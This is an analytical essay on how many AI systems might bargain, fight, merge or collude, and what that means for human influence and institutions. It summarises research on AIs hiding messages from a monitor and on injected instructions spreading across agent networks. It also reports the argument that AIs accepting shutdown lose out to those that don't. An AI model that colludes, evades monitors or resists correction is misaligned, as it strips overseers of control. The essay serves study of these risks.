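In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs legal rights to avoid conflict with people. They argue that people and AIs will by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. The rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would allow the two sides to make a long series of small trades. If each trade is worth $1 million to an AI and an attack would gain it $50 million once, the AI does better by keeping the peace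 as long as it expects more than fifty further trades. The approach works best while AIs still need something from people, such as maintenance work in data centres. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

All these arguments assume that the legal order survives. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* points out that customers can't switch to a competitor's product if the one they use has disabled the army and the courts.

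### Fighting, sharing and merging

Suppose one AI wants to build as many telescopes as possible and another wants to plant as many trees as possible. They have 100 units of energy between them. If they fight, the telescope AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war destroys 20 units, so the winner gets 80. On average, the telescope AI gets 48 units and the tree AI gets 32. Any peaceful split that gives the telescope AI between 48 and 68 units is better for both than fighting, so they could agree on 60 and 40. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why states ever fight when a bargain of this kind should leave both sides better off.

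If the two AIs split the resources, they remain armed rivals, and each might use a tenth of its share to guard against the other. They could avoid this by merging. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) describes a merger as building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of the two goals, then giving it everything the original AIs own. The table assumes that checking the new AI uses 2 units and that the new AI divides the remaining 98 in the agreed proportion.

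| Outcome | Energy for telescopes | Energy for trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (on average) | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Split, with both sides on guard | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Merger | 58.8 | 39.2 | 98 |

Merging benefits the rivals here if checking the new AI takes less than the 10 units they would otherwise use for guarding. Companies can merge too, but they have to keep paying to stop managers and staff from pursuing their own interests. Dai argued that AIs would avoid this ongoing expense because they would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

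The founders have to choose the weights carefully. Suppose every unit of energy produces the same number of telescopes or trees, and the new AI maximises 0.6 times the energy spent on telescopes plus 0.4 times the energy spent on trees. It would spend all its energy on telescopes, because each unit counts for more there. These weights produce a 60-to-40 division only if returns diminish in a particular way, such as when value grows with the logarithm of the energy spent. Otherwise, the founders could fix the two budgets in advance or have the new AI draw lots once, with a 60 per cent chance of serving telescopes alone.

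When the founders disagree about the facts, both can also expect to do better than they would under fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that the best joint policy must shift weight towards whichever founder's beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the telescope AI gives a new reactor an 80 per cent chance of working and the tree AI gives it 40 per cent. If the reactor works, the new AI multiplies the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.8 and 0.4, which makes the ratio 75 to 25. If it fails, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.6, and the ratio becomes 33 to 67. Both founders like this rule in advance because each expects its own prediction to do better. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares the process to settling a bet. After five such bets, all won by the telescope AI, the tree AI's goal would have a weight of only 2 per cent, so a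 merged AI could end up serving mainly one of its founders.

### Why a good bargain can fail

The tree AI would gain only 3.2 units by merging instead of guarding its own share, so it will refuse to merge if it thinks there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that its rival has rigged the new AI to build only telescopes. At 10 per cent, for example, it expects 35.3 units from a merger and 36 from a guarded split.

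Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI while it is being built than to prove what code an existing one runs. But *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs may have no explicit goals to combine, and compares reading another AI's code to reading a person's brain scan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that schemes in which agents read one another's code have yet to find practical applications. An AI that cheats may also be harder to punish if it can copy itself and hide.

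Rivals may also disagree about who would win a war. If the telescope AI puts its chances at 80 per cent and the tree AI puts its own at 60, they expect 64 and 48 units from fighting. These add up to 112, so no division of the 100 available units can give both AIs as much as they expect from war. Fearon pointed out that states have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it, so talking may not correct the mistake.

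A rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose the energy comes from a solar farm that will start working next year, and by then the telescope AI's chance of winning will have risen from 60 to 90 per cent. Next year it could expect 72 units from fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving at most 28 for the tree AI. The tree AI can expect 32 by fighting now, so it attacks. The telescope AI could promise to take only 60 next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise. If the telescope AI's chance of winning rose only to 80 per cent, the tree AI could still get up to 36 next year, and peace would be possible.

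Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power of this kind may cause several types of war. Such shifts are especially likely during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months can become overwhelming. A merger that both sides could verify would solve the problem, because the telescope AI would no longer exist separately and could not demand more later.

Binding promises could also solve it, but they are dangerous if a mistake can trigger them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were killed or incapacitated. Perimeter made the threat of retaliation more believable, but left little chance to stop a launch once something had triggered it.

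### What mergers would mean for people

If AIs could merge easily, Hanson's reason for expecting them to protect property would disappear. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, argues that AIs able to combine their goals would need no law to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not need to share the law that protects people.

The post also describes a drawback of keeping AIs under human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because people could later undo the deal. If merging brings a large advantage, the controllable AI falls behind. This problem is much less serious if verification stays difficult.

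People would have trouble joining such a merger. They probably couldn't tell whether a design for the new AI was rigged against them, and the AIs couldn't inspect a human mind to check whether a person would keep a promise.

Dai also considered minds that can't build a joint successor but can modify themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Such mergers could stop when two groups were left, since there would be no third party to check them. Two groups that can't verify each other's promises might be more dangerous than one AI or a hundred.

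### An ecosystem with no centre

AIs might instead become more numerous and more varied. Competing companies have a reason to let their AIs design new systems, choose suppliers and manage investments without waiting for human approval. If small systems suited to local conditions worked better than one large model, designs would multiply. AIs would build other AIs and trade with them in factories, on farms and in data centres, and nobody would be in charge of the whole.

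In such a world, the behaviour that spreads matters more than the behaviour any designer intended. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of AI agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at about 70 per cent and declined, and those based on Google's Gemini were often below 60 per cent. The models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems, but they show that groups of similarly capable agents can develop very differently under the same rules.

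The current market doesn't look much like this ecosystem. Training a leading model is so expensive that a few companies supply the models behind a vast number of agents. These agents have different jobs and owners, but the models they run on vary much less.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Votes and consumer choices also help, but they may become less effective once people are no longer needed.

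In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Companies therefore have to pay people and sell to them. If AI replaced most workers, wages would fund much less of that spending. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AIs could spread by themselves would not be limited in this way.

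Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People would be relatively disempowered if the economy grew a hundredfold while their share of income fell from 100 to 5 per cent. They would be five times as rich but direct only a twentieth of economic activity. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, people could buy only a quarter as much of either as before. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs.

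Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another would move the problem rather than solve it. For example, if people voted for a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they would depend on the government for money just when it stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the plan.

Jedlička objects that accounts like this one describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out strikes, protests, political movements and other conflicts that could slow AI or change its direction. A society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition would be unusual. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition between companies and between states to defeat it.

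Which of them is right may depend on timing. People have the most power to resist early on, while employers and governments still need them. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. People might see little reason to resist until they had lost most of their bargaining power. So far the case rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons rather than measurements of declining influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

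### Are many systems safer than one?

Many people who fear a takeover hope that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. For this to protect people, the AIs must have different interests, comparable strength and some reason to care what happens to people. Without the last condition, they could keep one another in check and still harm people, as the European powers did when they divided up most of Africa in the late nineteenth century.

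Having many AIs reduces some risks and increases others. If a disaster requires most of a hundred AIs to cooperate, one bad AI can do little. But if any one of the hundred could release a deadly virus, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. A balance of power works against threats that the other AIs can stop in time.

A shared flaw can also cancel much of the benefit of having many AI systems. Suppose that five AIs watch for attacks and each misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same attack only once in 100,000 cases. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in their common training makes all five miss an attack, they all miss about one in 100, which is 1,000 times as often. Hammond and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions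 through a network of up to a million AI agents.

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of AI groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when the systems share a goal. In an experiment, they trained one model on American rules on making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Better communication should solve many such problems, though it may not help when drivers have only a split second to react.

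Conflict arises when agents with different goals fail to reach a bargain that would benefit all of them. In tests where AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In a war game with eight countries run by AI agents, all five models tested showed some escalation. Both studies date from 2024, and simulated countries are a poor substitute for real ones. But more capable agents won't necessarily avoid conflict, because an agent better at pursuing its own interests may also be better at exploiting others.

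Collusion means AIs cooperate when people need them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. This is the best real-world evidence of the three, and it suggests fairly simple programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In one test, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time. Plans that rely on one AI to report another's misconduct are vulnerable to both problems.

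The evidence doesn't show that one AI would be safer. A single AI with bad goals would have no rivals to stop it, while several AIs that collude over prices might still disagree about seizing power. Several AIs could also compete for human support while people still had money, votes or physical control of data centres to offer. That protection would weaken if people became as dispensable as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

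### Institutions for AI systems

If having many AIs doesn't guarantee safety, people could try to design the rules under which they interact. Evans and colleagues compare this to a courtroom, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. They propose similar roles for AIs, with people holding some of them. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments respect the constitution. The proposal would work better if the auditor and the system it audits came from different developers, since copies of one model may miss the same problems.

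Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that inspectors could approve every agent separately and still miss that the agents are dangerous as a group. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents working together. For example, separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together produce a poison that none could design alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same gap between checking each agent and checking the whole system.

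Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that AI agents trade inside a "sandbox" economy with market rules, audits, reputations and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people design them and how easily transactions cross their borders. By default, nobody designs the economy and its borders are fully open, so AI agents take part in the ordinary human economy. A sealed economy is safer for experiments, but its agents can't do much useful work outside it, so companies will want to open the borders.

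Reputations also work only if agents can be identified. An agent that cheats can escape its bad reputation if it can delete itself and return under a new name. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend unique identifiers for agents, although these could threaten users' privacy.

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that institutions move more slowly than the systems they would govern. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world may have to make major decisions much faster than human institutions can. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule and AI makes research ten times as fast, the technology will advance in those two years as much as it previously would have in twenty.

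Some rules can take effect quickly if people agree on them in advance. In May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms contributed to the fall. A temporary halt in trading gave people time to react. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar automatic pauses for groups of AIs whose behaviour passes a set limit. AI auditors could also work as fast as the systems they watch. But the rules will need revising when a new kind of system appears. People may revise them too late, and leaving the job to AIs would give up more of the human influence that the rules were supposed to protect.

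### What growth alone implies

Few of these predictions follow directly from a growth singularity, here meaning an intelligence explosion.

| Prediction | Does it follow from a growth singularity? | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour becomes abundant | Largely, if growth raises the amount of work that AI can do with the available chips | Tasks that AI can do account for much of the economy's work |
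| Wages fall to the cost of running an AI | No | AI can replace people in nearly all jobs, chips are plentiful, and few customers insist on human work |
| Several AIs stay comparably strong | No | Discoveries spread quickly, or limits on growth let rivals catch up |
| Rival AIs merge into one | No | They have goals that can be combined, and each can verify the deal |
| AIs respect people's property | No | They rely on the same law as people, and no coalition gains by breaking it |
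| AIs become a varied ecosystem with no centre | No | Specialised designs beat general models, and owners give up close control |
| People gradually lose influence | No, although faster growth leaves less time to respond | Institutions stop needing people, and resistance fails |
| Many AIs keep people safe | No | The AIs have different interests, comparable strength and a reason to protect people, and can stop one another in time |
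| Institutions fall behind | Probably | People can't prepare rules in advance or speed up their decisions enough |
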